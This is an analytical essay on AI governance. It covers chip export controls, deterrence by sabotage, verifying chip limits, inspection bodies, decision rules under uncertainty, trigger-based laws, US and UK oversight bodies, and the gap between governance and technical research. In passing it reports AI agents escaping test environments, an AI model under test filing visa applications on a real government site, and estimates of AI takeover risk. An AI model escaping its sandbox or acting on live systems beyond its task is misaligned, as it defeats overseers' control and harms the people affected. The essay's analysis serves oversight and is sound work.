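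An American interim final rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres need a licence to use advanced American chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many American-owned users are exempt.

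China makes too few advanced AI chips to replace the American ones it would lose. Negele and colleagues cite reports that Huawei produced about 200,000 such chips in 2025, while Chinese companies had imported about one million from America the year before. Production is limited partly by the machines that make chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the equipment that prints the finest patterns, and the laser alone in one of its machines has 457,329 parts.

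Early reports suggest that the rule is hurting Chinese AI developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, usually releases a major model every six months and expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) describes delays to flagship models from two other Chinese companies, Z.AI and DeepSeek. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a headline estimate that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The gap was about seven months in mid-2026.

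These reports appeared about a week after the rule took effect, so they mostly describe what companies expect. Moonshot's estimate is for a complete loss of access, but the rule allows licences. American companies were also cracking down on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Nobody can yet say how much of any delay is due to the chip rule rather than this crackdown.

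A longer lead helps safety only if the leader uses it to slow down. With a nine-month lead over China, the United States could delay a dangerous model for six months and still be ahead. No single American company could delay that long and stay ahead, because its closest American competitor is at most about two months behind. The government would have to impose the delay on all of them.

Controls can also make an agreement more or less likely. A country that is losing may be more willing to sign, as China is in the story *AI 2040*. But it may also conclude that its rival wants dominance and invest more in making its own chips. In the game, that would lower $q$, the confidence that each country needs in the other.

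### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different strategy in 2025. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence, because it could not trust the rival's promises about how the system would be used. The sabotage would begin with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, escalate to bombing data centres. If every country knows this, they reason, none will try to build one. They call the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

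Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND objected that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also doubted that spies could tell when a project had become dangerous enough to justify a war. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other and might attack by mistake.

Their other objection concerns what the threatened country stands to lose. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote it, halting a project "would entail essentially the same costs" as having it destroyed. Suppose a successful project is worth 10, and a country that stops or suffers sabotage gets nothing. Any chance of success makes it worth continuing. If sabotage also destroyed equipment worth 5, continuing would pay

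$$10(1-s) - 5s$$

where $s$ is the chance that the sabotage works. This is below zero only if $s$ is above two-thirds. A few successful cyberattacks would therefore not be enough to deter a determined country.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of attack can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. A country that knows which methods would provoke an attack may choose safer ones, or move money from research to defences. They say that the risk of a mistaken attack comes from the race itself, and that their proposals would reduce that risk through talks, gradual escalation and inspections. They also point out that threats don't need an exact threshold. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be for it to respond with nuclear weapons, yet the threat still seems to deter such attacks.

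They do name one activity that should trigger sabotage, AI research with no people involved. But companies are likely to approach it gradually. Even METR's team, with access to Anthropic's staff and internal data, could give only a wide range for how much faster the company's models were improving. A foreign intelligence service would probably know much less. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. Predd and colleagues saw players in the Two Moonshots game have the same difficulty, even with an American company's claims.

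Sabotage will probably remain an option for governments whether or not any of them adopts it as a doctrine, but it is a poor basis for stability until both sides can see much more of each other's AI work than they can now.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China improve their intelligence gathering, keep up with each other's progress, prepare their societies for accidents and attacks, and promise not to attack each other's AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it.

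This advice conflicts with deterrence by sabotage. Mazarr wants countries to hide, disperse and harden their AI infrastructure so that nobody is tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja want data centres to stay vulnerable, because the threat of sabotage doesn't work otherwise. Dispersal would also make an agreement harder to verify, since inspectors can check ten large sites more easily than a thousand small ones.

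### What an agreement would have to verify

The remaining strategies are a negotiated halt or slowdown, which Katzke and Futerman favour in some form, and joint development, in which rivals build AGI together. Some people oppose any slowdown. In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could be safer because the greatest danger is the long period of uncertainty before AGI, when governments may misjudge each other. Miles Brundage in effect replies that racing makes developers cut corners and makes catastrophe more likely. Kreps is right that uncertainty is dangerous, but inspections would reduce it without adding the risks of rushing.

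Any agreement has to limit something that inspectors can measure. Chips are the best candidate, as in *AI 2040*, because few factories make them and large data centres are hard to hide. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a site with 100,000 chips needs 150 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can detect the buildings and the heat, and the electricity supplier has records of the power used. A site with 1,000 chips needs only 1.5 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary factory.

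Even a nearly complete count of advanced chips could miss a large number of them. If the world had 10 million and inspectors could account for 98%, the missing 200,000 would fill two sites of 100,000 each. Most of those chips might be broken, lost or scattered among small owners. To find out whether anybody had gathered them in one place, inspectors would have to combine the count with satellite images, power records and reports from whistleblowers.

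Training methods and copies of a model's parameters are almost impossible to count. A better method may fit in a short document, and a spy can copy the parameters. Better methods would also weaken a fixed limit on chips, as they weaken the compute thresholds in current laws, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit.

Inspectors could verify a cap on the number of chips by counting them, but to verify a ban on certain kinds of training, they would also need to know what the chips are doing. That requires access to the computers, which could expose commercial or military secrets. A sensible first agreement might therefore cover only the location and ownership of large groups of chips, so that each side could practice checking the other before either had to reveal much.

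### An inspection agency or a shared laboratory

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and CERN serve as models. The IAEA, founded in 1957, has inspected nuclear sites since its early years. CERN is the European physics laboratory, which its member states jointly own and fund.

An inspection agency would let each country keep its own AI industry, so governments would have less to give up. But the IAEA mainly checks countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the five states recognised as nuclear powers by the Non-Proliferation Treaty don't have to accept full inspections. An AI agency would instead have to start with the two most powerful countries, the United States and China. The IAEA also reports violations to the UN Security Council, where either country could veto action against itself. In practice, each would have to enforce the agreement against the other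 by leaving it or imposing sanctions.

A shared laboratory would remove the advantage of building AGI first, because every member would get it at the same time, but only if no member ran a secret project. It would therefore need inspectors as well. It would also put the world's most powerful technology in one place, under whoever controlled the board. CERN avoids most of these problems because it does no military work and publishes its results, which a laboratory building AGI could not safely do. Experts surveyed by the Millennium Project rated both kinds of institution about equally, but an agency is easier to start, and a laboratory would depend on one.

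In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 independent experts to report every year on the risks and effects of AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. Both deal only with non-military uses, and neither can inspect a data centre or order anyone to stop training a model.

The panel could still affect the race by changing what governments believe. In Abraham and colleagues' model, restraint becomes stable only when both countries believe the danger outweighs the prize. A report signed by both Chinese and American scientists would be better evidence of danger than a warning from either government, which the other might dismiss as a trick. The exclusion of military uses is a serious weakness here, because governments worry most about the military prize.

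In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) saw little sign in June of an arms control agreement for AI and described two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers.

### Countries without frontier companies

Most countries are not part of the rivalry over artificial general intelligence, but they share the losses if it goes badly. Negele and colleagues examine what Europe, the richest of these countries, could do about it, using evidence up to November 2025.

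Researchers found that European models were 6 to 12 months behind the leaders. The EU had about 5% of the world's AI computing power, and its start-ups received 6% of the venture capital invested in AI. In 2023, industrial electricity cost more than two and a half times as much in the EU as in the United States. Europe trains many good researchers, but many of the best leave for American companies.

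Governments also knew too little about what was coming. Britain's AI Security Institute started with £100 million and the freedom to pay more than usual civil service salaries. The EU's AI Office, which has to enforce the AI Act across 27 countries, started with €46 million and less flexibility. Lack of expertise is the cheapest of Europe's weaknesses to fix, and a government that can't judge a model's abilities will struggle to use its other advantages.

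The most valuable of those advantages is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines on which nearly all advanced AI chips depend. In theory the Netherlands could stop ASML from selling or repairing them. But ASML relies on American technology, and Europe relies on the United States for defence, energy and cloud computing, so the threat would be weak against the United States. It would work better against China, but China could retaliate economically and would have even more reason to build its own machines.

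Europe's other advantage is its market of about 440 million people. The EU has traded access to it before, requiring Switzerland to accept the free movement of people in return. It could similarly ask AI companies to guarantee Europeans access to their best models. However, companies can't guarantee access that their governments may forbid. Six months before Washington suspended foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Negele and colleagues warned that even allies were not guaranteed access.

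Other countries have looked for narrower roles. The United Arab Emirates is helping to pay for American data centres, and Singapore has brought researchers from many countries together to agree on priorities for safety research. Singapore's reputation for neutrality has not kept it out of the rivalry, since it is among the five countries newly subject to the chip licences.

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would have more influence if they acted together, because companies in each control a step in making the best AI chips. If their governments required buyers to register where every large shipment of chips ends up, they would create much of the record that an inspection agency would need, even before the United States and China agreed to set one up. The United States could block the plan, because its export rules apply to most of these companies, but it would also benefit from the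 register because it needs the same information to enforce its own controls.

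## Committing to a policy before the evidence is complete

A register of chip shipments would cost little, and governments could drop it if it proved useless. Most other measures on income, release, power and rivalry would cost more and be harder to undo. Governments would have to adopt many of them while experts still disagree about what AI will do and when.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change its course cheaply but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the AI version the "evidence dilemma". In the summary given by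 *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026), acting too early may entrench weak or badly aimed rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### The case for waiting and the case for acting early

The compute thresholds in European and Californian law show how an early rule can go wrong. According to Xavier, the safety report found that many recent gains came from refining models after their initial training and from giving them more computing time to answer. A rule based only on the scale of training misses some of that progress, and companies have already organised their compliance around the thresholds.

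Waiting is also valuable if it allows time to find out whether a danger is real. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a dangerous ability is coming. A licensing law would pay for itself if the danger were real and waste £10 billion if it were not, so passing it now has an expected cost of 0.7 × 10 = £7 billion. If a year's research would settle the question, and being a year late would cost £12 billion if the danger were real, waiting has an expected cost of 0.3 × 12 = £3.6 billion. Waiting is the better choice unless being late would cost more than 7/0.3, or about £23 billion.

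People who want to act early doubt that waiting a year would settle the question, or that the government could still act afterwards. Once a model's parameters are public, nobody can take them back, and a company far ahead of its rivals might be able to block legislation. In either case, acting late could be as bad as never acting.

Governments will not get some of the missing evidence unless they ask for it. In *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed their agents' escapes from test environments weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Reporting duties and government testing are the easiest measures to justify early because they produce evidence needed for later decisions.

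Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes are quick to notice and easy to correct. A legislature can follow this advice by giving a law an expiry date. The advice is less useful for measures that work only if people expect them to last. For example, a rival state won't give up a lead in return for a promise that lapses in two years.

### Expected value and least regret

Suppose a government can choose to wait, to prepare (by hiring testers, requiring incident reports and drafting a licensing law), or to start licensing now. The table illustrates this choice with invented figures for the net benefit of each policy, in billions of pounds.

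| Policy | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 4 | −20 | 28 |
| Prepare | 7 | 6 | −2 | 10 |
| License now | −4 | 3 | 8 | 14 |

A policy's expected value is the sum of its results in each possible future, each multiplied by the probability of that future. A sceptical minister who puts the chances of slow, moderate and rapid progress at 70%, 25% and 5% gets 7.0 for waiting, 6.3 for preparing and −1.65 for licensing, and so would wait. A worried minister who puts the chances at 20%, 30% and 50% gets −6.8, 2.2 and 4.1, and would license now.

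A government can use the least-regret rule without assigning probabilities to the possible futures. A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future. If progress is rapid, licensing yields 8 and preparing yields −2, so preparing has a regret of 10. The government chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is preparing. Neither minister would have chosen preparing by expected value, but both might accept it as a compromise.

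The method has two weaknesses. It gives a far-fetched future as much weight as a likely one, so whoever writes the scenarios has great influence over the answer. The answer can also change when someone adds a policy that would never be selected. Suppose an official adds a complete ban on development, which would yield −20, −10 and 14. The ban has a regret of 30 if progress is slow, which is too high for it to be selected, but it raises the best result under rapid progress from 8 to 14. The largest regret from preparing then rises to 16, while that from licensing stays at 14. The recommendation switches from preparing to licensing, although neither policy's results have changed.

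Expected value is the better method when experts roughly agree on the probabilities, because it uses what they know. Least regret is more useful when they disagree as widely as they do about AGI, but a government should check whether the answer changes when policies are added to or removed from the list.

In a May 2026 briefing, the World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence* argues that policymakers need preparation more than prediction, and recommends "no-regrets actions", which make sense in any future. Few policies strictly meet that description. Even preparing has a regret of 3 if progress is slow, because the government has paid for testers it didn't need. The council is right that governments shouldn't wait for agreement on when AGI will arrive, but they still need forecasts to decide how much to spend on preparation.

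### Rules that wait for a trigger

A legislature can also pass a law now that takes effect only if a specified event occurs. Xavier recommends such "if-then" rules for public bodies. Under these rules, stricter controls start automatically if a model shows a certain ability or incidents follow a certain pattern.

Suppose, in the illustration, that the government prepares now and starts licensing only once a model passes a stated test. If progress is slow or moderate, no model passes the test and the results are the same as for preparing alone. If progress is rapid, licensing starts a little late and the result is 5 instead of −2. The largest regret falls from 10 to 3. The sceptical minister would still narrowly prefer to wait, but the worried one would now choose this policy over immediate licensing, by 5.7 to 4.1.

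That assumes the trigger fires in time. If it does so with probability $p$, and the result is otherwise −2, the worried minister should choose the trigger only when

$$2.2 + 3.5p > 4.1$$

which means that $p$ must be above about 54%.

A trigger needs a measurement precise enough to show whether it has been met. If a law had set its trigger at a time horizon of eight hours, METR's wide error bars for Claude Opus 4.5 would have let lawyers argue either side. The law should therefore specify the test, the software, the number of runs and which figure decides whether the trigger has been met.

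A policy trigger has to fire early enough for the government to respond. Suppose officials consider a time horizon of 200 hours dangerous, horizons double every four months, and a licensing office takes a year to set up. Horizons would double three times in that year, so the trigger has to be set at 200/2³, or 25 hours. If the doubling time fell to three months, models would reach 400 hours before the office opened. Hiring the staff in advance is safer than guessing the right threshold, because it shortens the delay however fast horizons grow.

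Companies shouldn't be able to decide for themselves whether they have met the condition, as Anthropic did with its threshold for AI-accelerated research, because they could postpone the test or choose one their models will pass. Some triggers will still depend on companies' own records, since only they know, for example, how much of their research AI does. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, to make companies report this to the government.

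Finally, the law has to specify who acts and what they do. "When AGI arrives, the government will take appropriate steps to protect the public" meets none of these requirements. People already disagree about whether AGI exists, and by the time they agree, it may be too late for the law to help. The sentence also doesn't specify which official would act or what steps they would take.

A better trigger, also invented, might depend on a test that the government runs before a company's staff may use a new frontier model. Testers have the model try to take control of 50 sealed copies of hospital and utility networks that the company has never seen. If it succeeds on ten or more without human help, the commerce secretary must restrict it to approved defenders within seven days. The restriction ends after 90 days unless a second test, on different networks, confirms the result. This trigger would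 miss biological dangers, which would need a separate test.

The United States already has something similar, but it is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 puts the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of classified tests that determine which models deserve scrutiny, according to SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* (2026). The government then asks the developer for access up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The order makes clear who is in charge, and secret tests are hard to game, though outsiders can't check them. By the time the government gets access, a company may already have used the model internally for months.

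### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

Somebody has to choose the tests, read the results and advise ministers. Three bodies now do part of this work.

| Body | Mandate | Expertise | Access to company information | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Steering Committee (US) | Prepare the military for advanced AI, including AGI | Senior defence officials | No special right of access | Its members can change military policy |
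| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Assess AI's risks and recommend the federal role | Heads of agencies, with advice from the president's science advisers | Mostly what companies volunteer | None by law, but its members run powerful agencies |
| Government Office for Science (UK) | Help departments to test policies against scenarios | Foresight staff and outside experts | No special right of access | None |

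Section 1535 of the 2026 US defence act, which became law in December 2025, gave the defence secretary until 1 April 2026 to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The committee must forecast the path to AGI, assess what adversaries might do with it, and propose a policy that keeps appropriate human decision-making and lets people override AI systems. A report is due to Congress by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part.

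There is no public evidence that the committee has met. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had even set it up, and no announcement seems to have followed. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce meetings, so the committee may be working in private. In March, Senator Jim Banks wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking for a briefing within 60 days.

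The committee's members have enough authority to change how the armed forces use AI, but they already have demanding jobs. Congress gave them no dedicated staff or money and required only one meeting every three months. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that the members may meet only three or four times before the report is due, and worry that they will delegate it to subordinates who avoid the difficult questions. Hegseth has also already taken a side on one of the questions the committee ought to examine. A January memo states that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

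The evidence may arrive slowly. Another section of the same act gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to design a standard assessment for its AI models and until January 2028 to apply it to its major systems. That category excludes systems that are still in research or have fewer than 500 users a year, so a very powerful model used by 40 specialists might not be assessed.

The committee expires at the end of 2027. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have made preparing for AGI a continuing duty of the Pentagon's AI office. That makes more sense than a temporary committee, because the forecasts will need regular revision.

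### The White House task force and the British scenarios

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. The force has no budget or legal authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

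The task force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), starting a 120-day period that ends around 12 February 2027. It asked the president's science advisers to report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models, but not on jobs or the concentration of power.

Its access to company information is improving but still depends on goodwill. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. The task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and put Michael in charge of a reporting system. Yet Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the practices three federal agencies published the day after the charter are voluntary. Task force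 members met again on 12 November and discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. A law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats is due to expire in December.

The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over escaped agents, and it can formally demand information, which the task force can't. But because of Ferguson's position, companies will hesitate to volunteer embarrassing incidents to a task force that includes their investigator. The government could reduce this problem by sending reports to a separate office and limiting how the FTC may use them.

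In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, predicts that the task force will let the companies regulate themselves through a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. American brokers police their own industry through that authority, which Clayton oversaw as head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nguyen warns that nobody will trust six AI companies to define safety and judge their own compliance, and wants a national laboratory and civil society groups to help choose what to measure. Those choices would largely determine what any trigger could detect.

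Britain has offered its scenarios to all departments, and the health department has used them, but no single body has the job of deciding. This approach suits policies that differ by department, and it doesn't require officials to agree on when AGI will arrive. But the Government Office for Science can't make a department test its plans against the scenarios or change a plan that fails. The scenarios also leave out what government might do, so departments have to write their own triggers.

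The two American reports are due within two weeks of each other, and both could include triggers. Section 1535 requires forecasts over several periods and measurable goals for budgeting, but it doesn't require a plan for what the Pentagon should do if AI advances faster than forecast. For each forecast, the committee could specify the level of AI ability that would make a revision necessary and name the official who would then have to act.

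## Why governance research is said to lag behind technical research

An official choosing that level of ability would need research on what to measure and how to respond. People in the field often complain that such research lags behind technical safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. They may be comparing staff, money, publications or answers a government could use, and the result differs for each.

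### Counting people, papers and money

Governance has nearly caught up with technical research in headcount. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that AI safety organisations had the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff doing technical work and 500 doing non-technical work, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's earlier estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

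Part of that fivefold growth may be due to better counting. The trend in McAleese's newer data is growth of about 30% a year, which implies $500/1.3^3 \approx 230$ non-technical staff in 2022, more than twice the original estimate.

Many of the 500 also do no research. McAleese's detailed list has 45 non-technical organisations with 489 staff. Of these staff, 79 work for advocacy groups and 85 for three government bodies that mainly test models or enforce rules. The other 325 are about half the number of technical staff, and some are in supporting roles. McAleese lists 40 people at GovAI, an AI governance institute in London, but GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts only 17 of its 40 staff on the research team. The technical figures have errors too. McAleese lists 10 people at one research centre, although a member counted 18.

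The count also leaves out people who don't use the label. A labour economist who studies AI and wages, or a lawyer who works on liability, appears only if their employer is known for AI safety. Economists like these have produced most of the evidence on how AI is affecting jobs. If the count included all these people, governance might be the larger field.

Publication counts depend on how governance research is defined. When two people classified the same sample of online posts about AI in 2025, one judged 34% to be clearly relevant to governance and the other 12% to 15%. More than 300 researchers on Google Scholar now list AI governance as an interest, up from 45 in 2022, but some may have changed only how they describe their work.

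Funding is the hardest to compare. Companies pay for much of the technical work themselves and rarely publish the cost, so nobody can say with confidence whether technical or governance research has more money. A reply to *The Case for Non-Technical AI Safety/Alignment Growth & Funding* (2022) put AI governance grants by Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, at over $80 million, but that figure is about four years old. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, nearly twice as much as the year before.

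### Answers that a government can use

The complaint that governance research lags is most convincing when it is about a lack of answers. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, writes that decision-makers often lack essential information even about current AI, such as how much it raises productivity or whether it makes terrorism easier. They also lack a full picture of their options.

But technical safety research also trails AI capabilities. The AI Futures Project argues that companies have "no remotely adequate plan" for controlling a superintelligence. McAleese's trends imply that the number of technical staff doubles about every three and a half years and the number of non-technical staff about every two and a half, while the time horizons of AI systems doubled nearly twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Staff numbers and time horizons measure different things, but neither field is likely to keep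 up with AI capabilities by hiring alone.

Technical and governance research are behind in different ways. Technical researchers can often show that a method works on today's models, but not that it will work on much more capable ones. Governance researchers often can't show that a proposal works even today, because no government has tried it.

### Founders, funders and universities

One explanation is that technical people founded the field and fund what they understand. In *The Case for Non-Technical AI Safety* (2022), a doctoral student in law with a degree in AI complained that most grants and fellowships required or strongly preferred technical projects, and that legal research is hard to explain to a technical grantmaker. For example, a question about trade secrets may look obscure even though it determines whether outsiders can inspect a model.

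The reply about Open Philanthropy's $80 million also pointed out that the fund had a specialist in AI governance, and that other funders employed philosophers, economists and lawyers. The student conceded that the main shortage might be of people. A shortage of people is less plausible now, at least among beginners. GovAI received 18,000 applications for its fellowships in 2025 and took 81 fellows, about one in 220. Experienced researchers who could supervise beginners may still be scarce.

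McAleese's lists also give little evidence that governance organisations started later. About 44% of the governance organisations date from 2023 or after, compared with 43% of the technical ones. A better way to test whether funders' backgrounds are the problem would be to send matched technical and legal proposals to the same grantmakers, with and without a legal expert on the panel. If the expert made no difference to the decisions, that explanation would be wrong.

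Universities may have thought AGI too speculative to study. Garfinkel calls the premise on which GovAI was founded ten years ago "speculative at the time", when the most impressive systems played Go and Atari games. McAleese's lists include about 15 university groups doing technical work but only four doing governance. Universities' doubts about AGI would fit this difference, since a computer scientist could study safety as part of machine learning, while a political scientist had no similarly accepted field in which to study AGI. But McAleese may simply have missed law and economics departments. Records of hiring and rejected papers would be much better evidence, particularly if they showed that work on AGI did worse than equally good work on existing AI.

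### Feedback and access to information

Technical researchers can often run an experiment and see the result within days, while legal scholars may wait decades to see the effect of their work. *The Case for Non-Technical AI Safety* gives the example of a 1569 English case on the definition of a slave, which influenced a ruling in 1763, which in turn influenced another in 1824.

Slow feedback doesn't affect all governance research equally. Researchers including a GovAI economist ran a randomised trial of AI tools in legal work and found productivity gains of 34% to 140% on most tasks. If feedback is the main cause of the lag, research on AI's effects on productivity should be much further along than research on treaties or the concentration of power. It does seem to be, although it may also attract more researchers because existing employers and clients want the answers.

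Companies also hold much of the information that governance researchers need. Outsiders can download and test an open-weight model, but they don't have access to the minutes of company meetings about whether to release one. Even METR's team had to accept Anthropic's redactions. McAleese counts about 90 technical safety staff at leading AI companies and only 20 governance staff, though the governance count omits Anthropic.

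Staff numbers can't distinguish between these explanations, because interest, money and respectability all rose after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. New disclosure laws offer a better test because they change how much information is available in particular places on known dates. If research on companies' internal use of models improves soon after developers' summaries under California's SB 53 become available, and research on comparable subjects doesn't, then a lack of information was probably a large part of the problem.

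### Private discussion and the hope of a technical solution

Governance research can look thinner than it is because some of it is kept private. Researchers may fear spreading dangerous ideas, or may not have turned a discussion into a paper. Maas's literature review missed part of the field partly because some work was unpublished. An official with the right contacts may know more than the published record suggests, but people outside that circle cannot correct mistakes in work they have not seen.

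The lag can matter a great deal. In a small sample of private strategy documents from some years ago, all the writers assumed that safe and competitive AGI was possible at a reasonable cost, and so saw the main problem as stopping developers from skimping on safety. By then, technical researchers were discussing whether such AGI was possible at any feasible cost. If it was not, governments would have to coordinate to stop or slow development, which is a much harder problem.

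The same documents also fit the explanation that people expected technical research to solve most of the problem. A reader of *The Case for Non-Technical AI Safety* described an extreme version, in which the first safe superintelligence prevents anyone from building a dangerous one, perhaps by destroying the world's AI chips. Governance would then hardly be necessary. The student's research on criminal evidence shows why a technical solution might not be enough. Companies knew how to fix their flawed systems but sold them unfixed because that was faster and cheaper.

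Fewer people seem to hold the extreme view today. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000 and one of the oldest groups in the field, appears on McAleese's technical list as closed in 2024 and on the other list as an advocacy group from that year. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical AGI safety also proposes technical measures for misuse and misalignment, but treats "structural risks" as a separate category that it doesn't try to solve. Publishing old strategy documents, with dangerous details removed, would show how common the extreme view was and whether it affected what people chose to study.

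### The argument that political will is the bottleneck

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026) argues that the main problem is that governments and companies don't use the answers they have. Segerie runs CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank that does the kind of advocacy the essay recommends, and acknowledges this as a possible conflict of interest.

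One example is screening orders of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences, which the American government's AI Action Plan mentions but the law still doesn't require. Another comes from SaferAI's ratings of how companies manage risk. The highest-rated company, Anthropic, scored 35%, while a company that combined the best practices of all its rivals would have scored 59%. Anthropic could therefore have gained 24 of the 65 points it lacked by adopting practices already in use. No company earned the remaining 41, so the ratings are also evidence that some answers are missing or untried.

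Segerie cites estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote *AI 2040* and is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. Greenblatt tentatively estimated the risk of an AI takeover under several levels of effort. In "Plan D", roughly today's situation, perhaps ten people in each company are trying to implement safety measures, and the risk is about 45%. Under "Plan A", an enforced international slowdown like the one in *AI 2040*, it is about 7%. By July 2026 Greenblatt had raised the Plan A figure to about 19%, which reduces its benefit over Plan D from 38 percentage points to 26. Even this smaller benefit requires an almost ideal agreement.

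These figures are one person's judgement about situations that have never occurred. Greenblatt has a good record. He came second among 413 entries in a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025, as Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. But in the 2022 forecasting tournament, short-term accuracy was unrelated to views about long-term danger. A world able to sign such an agreement would probably differ from today's in other helpful ways, so the agreement would not account for all of the reduction.

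The estimate also doesn't show that advocacy is a better use of money than research. Part of the benefit comes from giving technical researchers more time, so it depends on their work. If a year of advocacy made Plan A one percentage point more likely, it would reduce the risk by

$$0.01 \times (45 - 19) = 0.26 \text{ percentage points}$$

A research project that lowered the risk under Plan D from 45% to 44.7% would do slightly better. Nobody knows which is easier to achieve. Greenblatt thinks Plan A is unlikely but worth pushing for, partly because a weaker version would still help.

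### What policymakers know and what they would accept

Segerie believes most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society, according to figures Segerie cites. Segerie also found that only one of 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance contained the word "takeover".

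A keyword search is a poor measure of what people worry about. A reader used an AI model to check every submission and found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or similar dangers. Segerie replied that only about ten discussed extinction or the permanent loss of human power. Both counts may be right, since they cover different things. Most of the writers seem to have given other problems priority.

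About 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. Segerie says the number doubles every five and a half months. But if the handful was five, the number has doubled only three times in about 40 months, or about once every 13 months. At that pace, reaching half of Congress would take about three years, compared with about 15 months at Segerie's pace. The difference matters for anyone hoping that political will rises by itself in time.

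Policymakers who understand the danger may still refuse to act. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Chinese leaders could understand every hypothetical risk and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI shared with foreigners. The concessions that would attract China, such as access to American research, are also those Washington is least likely to accept. Designing a bargain that both governments prefer to racing is a governance research problem that more briefings wouldn't solve.

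Others think strong political will could itself do harm. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, worries that early action will entrench bad rules, a version of Collingridge's dilemma. Segerie answers that doing nothing is much riskier if the chance of an AI takeover is about one in two, but someone who puts that chance at 1% has no reason to accept this answer.

Segerie's argument is strongest for cheap, well-understood measures such as DNA screening and incident reports. It is weaker for replacing lost wages or dividing power between rival states, where informed people who want to act still disagree about what to do.

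### Waiting for technical tools

Some governance proposals, such as licensing laws and treaties, can't work until engineers build the necessary tests and inspection tools. Friedman points out that the *AI 2040* team itself says engineers have not started some core verification work and are behind schedule on other parts. Segerie thinks basic methods are good enough to start with. Both can be right, because counting chips is much easier than checking what the chips are doing.

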